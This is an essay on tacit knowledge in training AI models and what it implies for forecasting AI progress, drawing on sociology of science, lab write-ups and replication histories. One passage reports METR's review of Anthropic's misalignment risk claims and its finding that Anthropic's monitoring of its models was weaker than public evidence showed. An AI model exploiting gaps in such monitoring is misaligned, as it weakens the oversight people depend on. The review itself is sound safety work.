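Some knowledge is easiest to pass on by pointing, because a full description would be too long or complicated to follow. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, and thinks an apprentice often learns it by walking around a machine, touching it and asking someone to take a part off.

People who train models do something similar when they chat with an unfinished model to see how it behaves. Hugging Face calls this "vibe testing" and considers it essential because it reveals quirks that test scores miss. While chatting with one version of SmolLM3, the team discovered that a bug in its data processing had deleted every system message from the training data. A system message is a set of standing instructions that comes before a conversation, such as whether to reason at length or answer briefly. A model trained without system messages won't learn how to follow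 them.

Once the team had found the cause, they could explain it in one sentence. What they had noticed before then was probably harder to describe, and the quickest way to convince a colleague would have been to let them talk to the model. Many things that staff learn about a model's character must start out like this. They become explicit when somebody traces them to a cause or writes a test that measures them. Publishing samples or releasing the model lets outsiders see these things for themselves without anyone having to describe them.

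Knowing about a quirk like the missing system messages helps with fixing a model but not with forecasting. An employee who has watched an unreleased model carry out a week's work without help, however, has strong evidence about what the public will be able to buy next year. They may find it hard to describe what was impressive, but they could show somebody in an afternoon. Because people choose what to show, an outsider who sees one success also needs to know how many attempts there were, and that number is easy to state.

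### Too much to write down

Collins imagines an old warehouseman who knows where everything is. He couldn't list the contents of the shelves, but if someone shows him a broken part, he will walk to the replacement. The company could number the racks and build a catalogue, but if the man is reliable, it may be cheaper to leave things as they are.

Collecting text from the web produces plenty of knowledge like this, because there are a great many websites and people learn different things about handling each one. A web page surrounds its useful text with menus, advertisements and links, and Microsoft AI found that standard tools for removing them often threw away the mathematics and code it most wanted. It therefore used different methods for different sites, including hand-written extractors for some. For Wikipedia, the team got better results by keeping the site's raw formatting code, although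 this made the text about three times as long.

A lab can make this knowledge explicit by releasing its software and data, without describing it in prose. The Allen Institute for AI did this with its OLMo 3 models in 2025, and Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, runs its experiments in public, including those that fail. Like Collins's warehouse catalogue, such a release costs money to prepare, and few people will read all of it. Hugging Face admits that its own playbook is too long to read in one sitting. Commoncog expects some relational knowledge to stay tacit forever because writing it down is too much trouble when people can talk to each other.

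No single detail of this sort, such as Wikipedia's formatting, would change a forecast about AI in 2030. But the total number of details matters for forecasting how quickly a new company could catch up. If there are tens of thousands of them and each takes a day to rediscover, a newcomer without experienced staff is years behind, however much computing power it buys.

### What the expert forgets to mention

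An expert who tries to tell a learner everything can still leave something out, because the expert has to guess what the learner already knows. This is why Collins thinks mismatched saliences are a stronger sort of relational tacit knowledge than secrets.

Even laser builders who had heard that the leads should be short could make them too long. Bob Harrison, one of the scientists Collins watched at work, made leads that he considered short, but other builders meant something much shorter, and his laser didn't work. Later, when people understood the electronics, they could give a maximum length of eight inches.

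Testing an AI model involves equally small details. In one public set of programming problems, Microsoft AI reports, the instructions and the problems use different characters to mark the end of a line. People reading the test can't see the difference, but the model receives it, and how well it handles it depends on what happened to be in its training data. A well-known mathematics test requires the answer to be inside a particular formatting command, so a model that solves the problem but leaves out the command gets no credit. The team says that effects like these have complicated many of its experiments, and that both new and experienced researchers misread the results.

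Such things usually come out when two people work side by side, or when somebody loses a week to the problem and writes a warning. Some would be useful to forecasters as well as engineers because they would correct a mistaken forecast. For example, many tests of knowledge use multiple-choice questions, and according to Microsoft AI, models in pretraining learn to handle that format only at a surprisingly large scale. On a plot of scores against model size, small models would all score about as well as somebody guessing, and then scores would rise sharply. The smaller models may have been acquiring knowledge all along and lacked only the ability to answer with a letter. A forecaster who doesn't know this may conclude that knowledge arrives suddenly at a certain size and that other abilities will too.

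For this reason, during pretraining the company prefers to measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, including good worked solutions. This measure is smoother, and it takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write out answers. It would also be better to extrapolate, although somebody would still have to work out what a given improvement means for the jobs a model can do.

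### What nobody has noticed

AI teams rarely start from nothing, so most of them probably have some unrecognised knowledge, like the first laser builders to copy a short lead. Hugging Face points out that the Chinese company Alibaba based its first Qwen models on the design of Meta's Llama, and that Kimi K2, another Chinese model, started from the design of DeepSeek-V3. Teams do this because earlier builders have already found many of the ways a design can fail. A team that copies a proven design benefits from those discoveries whether or not it knows what they were.

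The playbook contains a likely example from SmolLM3. The team wanted the model to handle long documents, and the usual advice is to add more of them to the data near the end of training. They tried adding books, articles and artificial documents, and were surprised that none of it helped. Their best guess is that the ordinary mixture already contained enough long documents, about a tenth of the total by their estimate, and that an earlier choice about how the model keeps track of word order also helped. If they are right, the model learned to handle long documents partly from data that nobody had included for that purpose. Another team might have filtered out the long pages for some unrelated reason and never understood why its model was worse.

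Microsoft AI describes two ways a lab can credit the wrong thing. First, when the company removes duplicates, it keeps a document that appears in two datasets only in the one that ranks higher on a fixed list. Changing one dataset can therefore remove documents from another, which makes the changed dataset seem more valuable even though the model gets no new data. Second, engineers have often spent years speeding up the software for an established design, so a newer design may look worse just because nobody has done the same for it.

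The cure for unrecognised knowledge is to change one thing at a time and see what happens. Researchers call such an experiment an ablation. It is expensive with a large model, so labs use small ones, but an improvement that helps a small model often shrinks or disappears in a larger one. Microsoft AI deals with this by training a "ladder" of models of increasing size, with and without the change. It first fits a scaling law to the models without the change:

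L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss, C is the cost of training, and E is the loss that would remain however much the company spent. A and α are numbers that the company fits to its results, and α determines how fast the loss falls as spending rises. Now suppose that a model with the change reaches a loss L′ at a cost C′. The company solves the formula for the cost at which the old design would have reached the same loss, and divides that by C′:

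efficiency gain = [A / (L′ − E)]^(1/α) / C′

A gain of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30% more compute. The team can repeat the calculation at each size to see whether the gain lasts.

The answer can depend on whether a lab measures training in arithmetic operations or in time. Microsoft AI's model is a mixture of experts, meaning some of its layers contain many small networks (512 here), and the model sends each token to only a few of them (8). The team compared a version with these layers throughout to one that alternated them with ordinary layers. Measured in arithmetic operations, the best version with experts throughout had a gain of 1.03 over the alternating one, so it looked 3% better. Measured in time on the company's own machines, its gain was 0.82, meaning the alternating version could reach the same loss in 82% of the time. Microsoft AI chose the alternating version,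 but a company with different chips or software might reasonably have chosen the other.

An efficiency gain is a conditional prediction about one change, and a lab's complete history of such gains would be much more useful to a forecaster. As an invented example, suppose a lab adopts four changes in a year, each with a gain of 1.2 that holds up in large models, and that the gains multiply. The combined gain is 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, so the lab can reach the same loss with roughly half the compute. If the next year's combined gain were only 1.3, the lab's methods would be improving more slowly, and an outsider might not find out for some time.

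### What labs have managed to write down

Collins says that people can make relational knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time". They can't do it all at once, because people will always keep some secrets, misjudge what learners need to be told, and fail to notice some facts. The two published accounts give some idea of which bits people can write down.

Experimental comparisons are the easiest tacit knowledge for labs to write down, but Microsoft AI has also written down its priorities. The formula that combines its internal tests into one score gives coding a weight of 50%, mathematics and the other sciences 17.5% each, general knowledge 10%, and languages other than English 5%. Without these weights, a new employee could have taken months to learn how much the company cared about coding. Forecasters can also use them to judge where its models are likely to improve.

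Failed ideas are also easy to describe, though research papers usually leave them out. Hugging Face's playbook warns that scientific papers sound like ideal training material but can make small models worse, perhaps because their style is so narrow. The playbook also spends a lot of space on general working rules. It tells readers never to change a design without testing that the change helps, and it says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year.

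Teams also have stories of things going wrong. SmolLM3 was due to train on 11 trillion tokens, and the team had split each layer of the model across several chips. A mistake in how the chips drew random numbers made half of the model's starting values wrong. The loss curve looked fine, but the model did worse on tests than the team expected. They happened to have scores from partly trained versions of SmolLM2, a predecessor about half the size, and SmolLM3 was doing no better. It would have cost nearly twice as much to train for about the same result, so the team started again after a trillion tokens. Their advice, which is simple enough for anyone to follow, is to test early and to ask other teams for scores from their partly trained models.

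So much of what engineers might call "experience" can be written down, but this doesn't show that all of it can. Companies choose what to publish, and they have good reason to keep the most valuable lessons for themselves. SmolLM3 is also tiny by the standards of a frontier lab, and the playbook warns that new problems appear at larger sizes. Tunstall, one of the playbook's contributors, says in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that really mattered never reach the final paper. The playbook is an attempt to record those decisions, but it is vague about how to choose experiments. It suggests asking whether a change will help the model's intended use or make training run better. Thousands of possible changes would pass that test, and a team can try very few of them.

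Most of these lessons would help someone train a model but would not change a forecast, with a couple of exceptions. Microsoft AI reports that its model is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests, even though it used no text from other language models in pretraining and did not train on the outputs of other companies' models. This suggests that a newcomer with Microsoft's money can catch up without copying the leaders' outputs. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. If so, a shortage of specialists is unlikely to hold back companies that want to repeat what the leaders did a year or two earlier.

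### Letting a few outsiders in

A company that won't publish something may still show it to a few outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed with the claim as a best guess, based mainly on the limits of what the models could do and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

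Anthropic had shown METR examples that it left out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a very clear case of relational knowledge, because Anthropic could state it, METR understood it when shown it, and it changed METR's mind about something important. It is more relevant to forecasting accidents than to forecasting what models will be able to do. Readers of the review still can't see the examples, so they know only the direction in which METR's view changed and have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

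Anthropic went further in the same month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

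Someone who works inside a lab can learn more than someone who reads documents the lab has picked. They can be told secrets, watch a demonstration, and ask about something the staff thought too obvious to mention. They may also notice a habit the staff have stopped noticing. But only part of this will reach the public. A redaction may remove the example that would let readers judge for themselves, and an evaluator whose agreed scope is safety may have no reason to write about how fast the models are improving.

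Working alongside people also creates trust. The Glasgow physicists who wanted to repeat the sapphire measurement spent a week in Moscow in 1998. They didn't see the Russians obtain the result, but Collins reports that within a few days they were sure it was genuine, because of how carefully the Russians worked and the sort of people they seemed to be. They stayed sure through months of their own failed attempts, and in 1999 they turned out to be right.

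An evaluator who spends months in a lab may come to trust its staff in the same way. That trust might be good evidence, since it is hard to mistake careless people for careful ones when you work closely with them. But it would be difficult to explain to anyone who hadn't been there, and an evaluator who likes the staff could become too lenient. The Glasgow team could eventually check their trust against a measurement, but evaluators who vouch for a lab's safety may have no such check until something goes wrong.

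### Who gains from calling it tacit

Lynch takes relational knowledge more seriously than Collins does, because the border between tacit and explicit is unclear there. He argues that people exploit this ambiguity in labour disputes and when a profession wants to protect its independence. Whether a skill counts as something anyone could write down can matter a great deal in these cases, because workers whose job fits in a manual are easier to replace or supervise. Lynch would therefore study who draws the line between tacit and explicit, when they draw it, and what they gain from it, rather than treat tacit knowledge as a substance that people possess.

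People in the AI industry may describe the same know-how differently depending on their interests. A company that sues over trade secrets has to say that its know-how consists of specific things a departing engineer could take. The engineer will prefer to say that it is personal skill, which American law generally lets workers take to their next job. If a regulator proposes rules for training models, the same company may find it convenient to say that the work depends on judgement that nobody could put into a rule.

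People in and around the labs sometimes say that only insiders can really understand AI progress. Lynch's criticism suggests asking what they gain by saying so. If the public believes them, lab staff will seem the only people qualified to say how fast AI is moving, how dangerous it is and what the government should do, and they will never have to show their evidence. The claim also confuses evidence that outsiders couldn't understand with evidence that they could understand but the company won't let them see. Much of the evidence in this section that would change a forecast is of the second kind, such as private test scores, the speed at which a company can build data centres and the history of its efficiency gains. An economist could make good use of any of these without having trained a model.

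A claim can be both self-serving and true. The physicists who had built working lasers also had an interest in seeming indispensable, but nobody Collins met had built one from written sources alone. METR, which doesn't work for Anthropic, changed its view of the company's monitoring after seeing information the public couldn't. People without access are missing something, and they may not know what. For example, a forecaster who has only public test scores may not suspect that a few of them depend on how a file marks the end of a line.

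This reply is strong on the question of how to train a model. For forecasting, it supports a narrower claim than people make, because METR's reviewers were outsiders too. They needed access and enough background to interpret what they saw, but they didn't need to have built Anthropic's models. Insiders who say that outsiders can't understand AI progress have a stronger case when they mean something they couldn't show even to a reviewer with that access and background.

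## What outsiders can reproduce without contact with the lab

METR learned about the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic gave it access. Most outsiders have only what a lab publishes, and how well they can reproduce its results from that is a rough test of how much the lab left out. If they can reproduce a result, almost everything essential to it could be written down. If they keep failing until someone visits the lab or changes jobs, the documents lacked something they needed.

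If a team fails to reproduce a result from documents alone, the failure doesn't reveal which kind of knowledge was missing, as with the TEA laser. The team may also have had the knowledge but lacked the money. Success can mislead too, since the team may have reinvented what the documents omit or known it already from similar work, as an experienced cook already knows how to "fold in the egg whites."

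### Lard, silk and patience

Collins's sapphire study is a good case to start with because the result is a single number, the crystal's quality factor, or Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the time in seconds for the vibration to shrink to about 37% of its starting size is

τ = Q / (πf)

Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q, meaning that its vibrations die away very slowly, for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. The Moscow group reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had all tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow had got past about 5 × 10⁷. The samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so measuring a Q of 10⁸ meant waiting about 13 minutes as the vibration decayed.

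Nearly every mistake in this experiment makes the crystal look worse, because energy leaks into the thread that holds it, the clamp or the remaining air. A low reading could therefore mean poor technique or a poor crystal, and Western physicists couldn't rule out that the Russians had special crystals. In June 1999, after working with the Moscow physicist for a week, the Glasgow group measured a Q above 10⁸. They then got a similar figure from a crystal grown in America, so technique had been at least a large part of the problem.

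Some of that technique was already in print. In a 1985 book, the Russians wrote that a fatty film, "e.g., pork fat", was important where the thread touched the crystal. The Glasgow group used a laboratory grease until they watched the visitor work, and then bought lard. The book also had a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. The visitor replaced Glasgow's steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk, which he sometimes greased by running it behind his ear. Grease from some of the Glasgow physicists worked better than grease from others, and their notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

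The group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, but the visitor would carry on for days, changing things by tiny amounts. He also saved time by pumping out less air for trial runs, which roughly halved the wait of two and a half hours.

Collins classified most of this as mismatched saliences, things easier to show than describe, and unrecognised knowledge, all of which his later scheme treats as relational. He found no sign that the visits had passed on anything like the unconscious mastery of a language, because both groups already shared the broad language of their science. Western groups had gone two decades without the result, apparently because they lacked knowledge that somebody could mostly have told or shown them. It was also possible to get the result without contact. In July 1999 an Australian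 group briefly reported matching the Russian results independently, with tungsten wire.

Collins recommended that scientists show how hard an experiment is by publishing how many months and attempts the first success took, and how many a new sample takes now. This information might have given the Glasgow researchers some of their patience years earlier.

### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

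The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, though people often say this is impossible. Explicit knowledge is hard to lose once enough libraries hold it, but skills decay without practice and disappear if nobody teaches them. If everyone stopped designing and building the weapons for, say, two generations, later designers would have the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

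The book version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, tests this on countries that tried to copy the first American plutonium bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had helped design it, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description. The Soviet team had no contact with anyone else from the American project, and took four years to produce a near copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The team's leader recalled that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, but took five years. In 1944 its planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

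Iraq had a well-funded nuclear weapons programme, a thorough collection of published research, and much of the necessary equipment, which it bought from Western companies. It still had no bomb in 1991, after about fifteen years. An Israeli air raid had destroyed a reactor, but Iraq was also short of skilled people.

Other evidence suggests that bomb design does not depend heavily on local skills. If it did, one would expect more failures abroad, but as far as anyone knows, every country after America succeeded with its first test, whereas Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed with its first two. Three of the four countries that followed America from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made that step faster than America had. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the copyists may have lacked only explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They also decline to infer from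 these histories how many months it takes to design a bomb, because each country had to produce its own nuclear material and their budgets and urgency differed.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, a US government test in which Livermore asked three young physicists to produce a credible weapon design using only unclassified sources. They succeeded, but only on paper. The Soviet and British teams started with a design that was known to work and still spent years building it.

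### Copying GPT-3

A paper about an AI model is also closer to a design than to a finished product. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 without releasing the model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, tracks what other organisations did next. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after 7 months. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months, in May 2022. The study found only one other explicit attempt to copy it, by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, and that attempt had not succeeded.

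The biggest obstacle to building models like GPT-3 was computing power, and the second was finding people with the right experience. Ideas and data were lesser obstacles, because OpenAI and others had published most of the ideas, and data was cheap. DeepMind and Google already had chips and engineers, but they seem to have lacked the conviction that such models were useful and would reliably improve with size. Cottier guesses that just knowing about GPT-3 sped both of them up by about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Britain's first atomic test had a similar effect on France, where many had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb.

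The study also estimates how far money can replace skill. With about $2 million of computing, only the top three to seven labs could have reproduced GPT-3 in 2022, because it would have required owning the chips and getting nearly everything right the first time. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could afford to waste some of the money. By these very rough figures, a top lab's know-how and cheaper hardware together saved about $8 million, and a company willing to spend that much more could learn from its own mistakes instead.

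*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the mistakes and accidents in a training run. The team took most of its settings from OpenAI's paper, partly to reduce the risk of instability, but the loss still diverged repeatedly, meaning that it shot up and didn't come back down. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's numbers, usually got the run going again. Hardware failures also forced at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones over two months.

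The team noticed that the loss tended to diverge when a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero collapsed, and when the outputs of the model's last layer grew too large. It therefore restarted from checkpoints where the scaling factor was still healthy and after which the outputs would soon shrink. Some other ideas failed. For example, the team switched to a simpler method of updating the model, saw progress stall, and switched back.

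Meta published all this, along with the logbook its engineers kept during the run. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on a forum for machine-learning students, describes the logbook as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. Lockwood, in notes on *OPT-175B*, calculates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. Very few scientific papers include anything this close to what Collins recommended. A team that reads the logbook will at least know that dozens of restarts are normal and not a reason to give up.

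It is less clear whether Meta reproduced GPT-3. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3's scores on ten standard tasks and did worse on a few. On one reading test, the Meta team couldn't get OpenAI's published score even when it ran OpenAI's own model through the company's paid service, and it suspected that the two companies gave the test differently. Many people who used both models thought OPT-175B was much worse in practice than they would have expected from its scores, which suggests that a copy can do well on the published tests and still lack something they don't measure. The diffusion study counted OPT-175B as a success, but its author later had doubts about that.

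### From o1 to R1

By 2024 the leading labs were publishing much less. That August, Schneider and Hauser asked two podcasters who cover AI engineering how secrets get out (*What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, 2024). Shawn Wang said they spread through San Francisco parties and people changing jobs. But Wang thought that running enormous clusters of chips took hard-won expertise specific to each company's machines, and that the gap between closed models and freely available ones was widening. Alessio Fanelli argued that anyone who stole GPT-4 would already be two years behind.

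On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Such a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's announcement said that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to do this, and that its accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to think. It gave no recipe, and the company hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Other companies followed quickly:

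| Date | Release | Time since o1 preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | The Chinese company DeepSeek previews a reasoning model | 10 weeks |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with a paper on its training | 19 weeks |
| 28 January 2025 | Hugging Face announces Open-R1, an attempt to reproduce R1 in public | 20 weeks |
| March 2025 | ByteDance and Tsinghua University publish DAPO, an open training recipe | 6 months |

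R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, and the full version of o1 scored 79.2%. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a surprisingly simple method. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its score is

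Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where the mean and standard deviation are over all the attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the first sort of attempt more likely and the second sort less likely. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, this method, with a small extra reward for laying out the answer properly, raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also reported two ideas that hadn't worked for it: marking each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through a tree of partial answers. Both had been popular guesses about how o1 worked, so the paper saved other teams from some expensive wrong turnings.

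When Hugging Face launched Open-R1, it listed what DeepSeek's report had left out: how DeepSeek put together its training problems, the training code, which settings worked best, and how results depended on the amount of data and computing power. In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried the published method on an open model with 32 billion parameters and scored 30% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same starting model. They complained that the companies were concealing key details, and looked for their own fixes.

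Their fixes raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. One fix alone raised it by eight points. If all the attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every rᵢ equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team therefore discarded such problems and drew new ones until the batch was full. This trick is easy to understand once someone has explained it. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it used the same one, but the outsiders found a version of what they had been missing in about two months, and it can be explained in a paragraph.

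The reproductions did get important help from starting with open models that another company had already trained. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models rewards at random, and its score on a set of mathematics problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Something in Qwen's earlier training had apparently prepared it to improve. A team that built on Qwen benefited from that training without knowing what it was, much as the early laser builders benefited from a short lead.

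### Why the followers were so fast

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. The leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparing release dates makes the gap look smaller than it is. There are at least five explanations for why the gap isn't larger, and they have very different implications for tacit knowledge.

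DeepSeek may have found much of the method on its own. It had published the scoring formula above in February 2024, seven months before o1. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said after R1 came out that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a paper on a comparable model on the same day as R1. When several groups reach an idea at about the same time, their speed is weak evidence of how easily knowledge spreads from the first group, because most of that knowledge may never have reached the others.

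OpenAI had also given a large hint by announcing that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and kept working as the company spent more on it. A research director considering this among ten possible projects could drop most of the others. A hint like this is explicit and only a sentence or two long, and it is more useful to a team that already knows how to do the rest.

Hiring and gossip probably matter more between American companies than between America and China, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. As Fanelli pointed out to Schneider and Hauser, how much a departing employee can recreate depends on what they worked on. Some people have good ideas but have never run the machines. If know-how turned out to spread mainly through hiring, that would suggest that much of it was hard to write down, or at least that nobody had written it down.

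Computing power was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, but adding reasoning to an existing model was cheap. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the final training run of the model it was built on. This difference in cost partly explains why copying GPT-3 took 23 months and copying the reasoning model took about four. The second copy may have required just as much unwritten skill, but more companies could afford to try.

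The last explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It can work better than copying the method. DeepSeek got 47%, the score the DAPO team was trying to match, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter model, and 72.6% by training the same model on answers written by R1. If followers mostly catch up this way, their success is not evidence that the leaders' know-how can be put into words, because the abilities passed from one model to another without anyone having to explain them.

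On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

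The second view fits the public evidence better, at least for R1. OpenAI was hiding o1's raw reasoning, so nobody could simply train on it, and the DAPO team got good results by rewarding correct answers. Microsoft AI also got close to the leaders without distillation. But DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 had some outside help. R1 is also nearly two years old, and companies may rely on distillation far more now. We can't tell how much from the public evidence.

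The leading labs' unreleased models offer a better test, because nobody outside can distil a model they can't use. If followers often match an ability before the leader has released it, they must be getting it some other way. If they nearly always match it a few months after release, they may be distilling the model, or the release may have given them a useful hint.

### Agents with only a paper to go on

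With AI agents, researchers can run the documents-only test many times and know what the copyist has been given. In *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without using the original code. Each agent had to write its own software, run the experiments and get matching results. With help from the people who wrote the papers, the team divided the work into 8,316 small requirements and graded each one.

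In April 2025 the best agent in the main comparison, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. On three of the papers, the team also tested people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning. Their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. o1 was ahead for the first few hours and then stopped improving, while the people kept improving.

Scores rose quickly. In late 2025 a system called DeepCode, from the University of Hong Kong, scored 75.9% on those three papers, against 72.4% for the best human attempts. These scores come from an easier version of the test, which grades the code without running it, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones. Agents have improved so much since then that both sets of scores are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

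A low score on this test doesn't show that a paper left something out, because the agent may just be bad at the work. People may also score low because they had only 48 hours. A high score is more informative because it shows that the text was enough for a reader with the right background. An agent that has read most of the public internet has a lot of background, including published logbooks and forum posts about failed runs, so it may need less explanation from a paper than a person would. The amount a lab has to explain to be understood may therefore be shrinking.

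PaperBench also gives its agents a short list of clarifications from the people who wrote each paper. The benchmark's creators asked for these even though reviewers had rated the papers among the best at the conference. Conference papers are also relatively easy to reproduce, because their writers want other people to follow them and the experiments usually fit on a few chips. An agent that can reproduce one may still be unable to reproduce a frontier lab's largest run from a report written to disclose little.

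### What a delay measures

The length of a delay is not a reliable measure of how much know-how nobody could write down, so we can't conclude from the delays that GPT-3 contained a lot of it and o1 contained little. A delay also includes the time a company takes to notice the result, decide to copy it, get the chips and train the model. Meta's delay was 23 months, but the OPT-175B project itself took an estimated 78 days. For most of the remaining time, nobody at Meta was stuck on a problem that a conversation with OpenAI would have solved. The R1 delay, by contrast, leaves out some of DeepSeek's work, which was finished before the start of the period being counted.

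The length of a delay also isn't proportional to the amount of missing knowledge. One unmentioned fact about a short electrical lead could indefinitely prevent a laser from working, while a large team might rediscover hundreds of small settings in a month by running experiments in parallel.

A short delay is better evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. DeepSeek's engineers had already trained large models, so they shared much of OpenAI's tacit knowledge before they read anything about o1. Their success suggests that whatever o1 added was either easy to state or easy for experts to find, not that somebody could learn to train large models by reading. Similarly, Glasgow's success with silk and lard doesn't show that a lawyer could have done the same.

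Some forecasts are possible without knowing which kind of knowledge was missing. If rivals have repeatedly matched new abilities within a few months, a government can expect the next ability to spread about as fast, as long as chips, publication habits and access to the leading labs' models stay much the same.

It would take an experiment to measure how much of a lab's know-how people could write down. The lab could choose an unpublished result and recruit several equally experienced outside teams to reproduce it, all with the same chips and deadline. Some would get a written report, others would get the report and could send questions to the people who did the work, and the rest would spend a month in the lab. If written answers helped as much as the visit did, most of what the report left out was knowledge the staff could explain when asked. If only the visitors succeeded, the lab could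 interview them about what they had picked up, add it to the report, and try again with new teams.

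## Somatic tacit knowledge: trained perception and intuition

Staff at an AI lab might be able to do things they can't explain, even to a visitor who spends a month there and gets honest answers to every question. Some of this ability is somatic knowledge, held in their bodies and brains. An outsider who wants to use that knowledge in a forecast has to trust the person who has it, unless somebody else can put it into words or build a machine that does the same job.

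### Cycling on an asteroid

In Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle, the radius of the turn is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of tilt. For small tilts, measured in radians, the radius is about v²/(gα), where g is the strength of gravity. A cyclist doing 5 metres per second who has tipped by 2 degrees therefore needs a curve with a radius of about 73 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is four times as large. Nobody has time to work this out on the road, because an uncorrected tilt nearly triples every third of a second if the weight of the bicycle and rider is centred about a metre above the ground.

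Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, imagines riding a bicycle on a small asteroid with almost no gravity. If gravity there were a millionth of Earth's, the bicycle would take more than five minutes to tilt as far as it does in a fraction of a second on Earth. The rider could look up the right steering angle in a booklet and adjust the handlebars, much as people follow instructions for flat-pack furniture. The task is the same in both places, so Collins concludes that people can't use the steering formula on Earth because their brains and reactions are too slow.

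The formula may not describe what cyclists actually do. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, cites a study of the tracks that wet tyres leave on dry ground. Riders who entered a turn quickly first steered briefly away from it, though most riders believe they simply steer the way they want to go. Gourlay goes too far in saying that Polanyi was completely wrong about how people keep their balance, because steering away tips the bicycle into the turn, and the rider can then steer towards the tilt as Polanyi described. But Gourlay has a point that a rule can be correct for a task without anybody following it. Some movements may not depend on a stored rule at all. On one influential theory, people break into a run automatically because of how their muscles, nerves and skeleton work together.

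### Typing without knowing where the keys are

Collins can touch-type, but when he tried to write out the keyboard layout without looking, he had no idea where the letters were, even though his fingers found them well enough to type the book. He also reports that skilled copy typists can type nonsense almost as fast as sense, whereas he needs meaningful words. Nobody could tell from a finished page which method the typist had used. Two experts with equally good results may therefore rely on different things, so a description of one expert's skill may not fit the other's.

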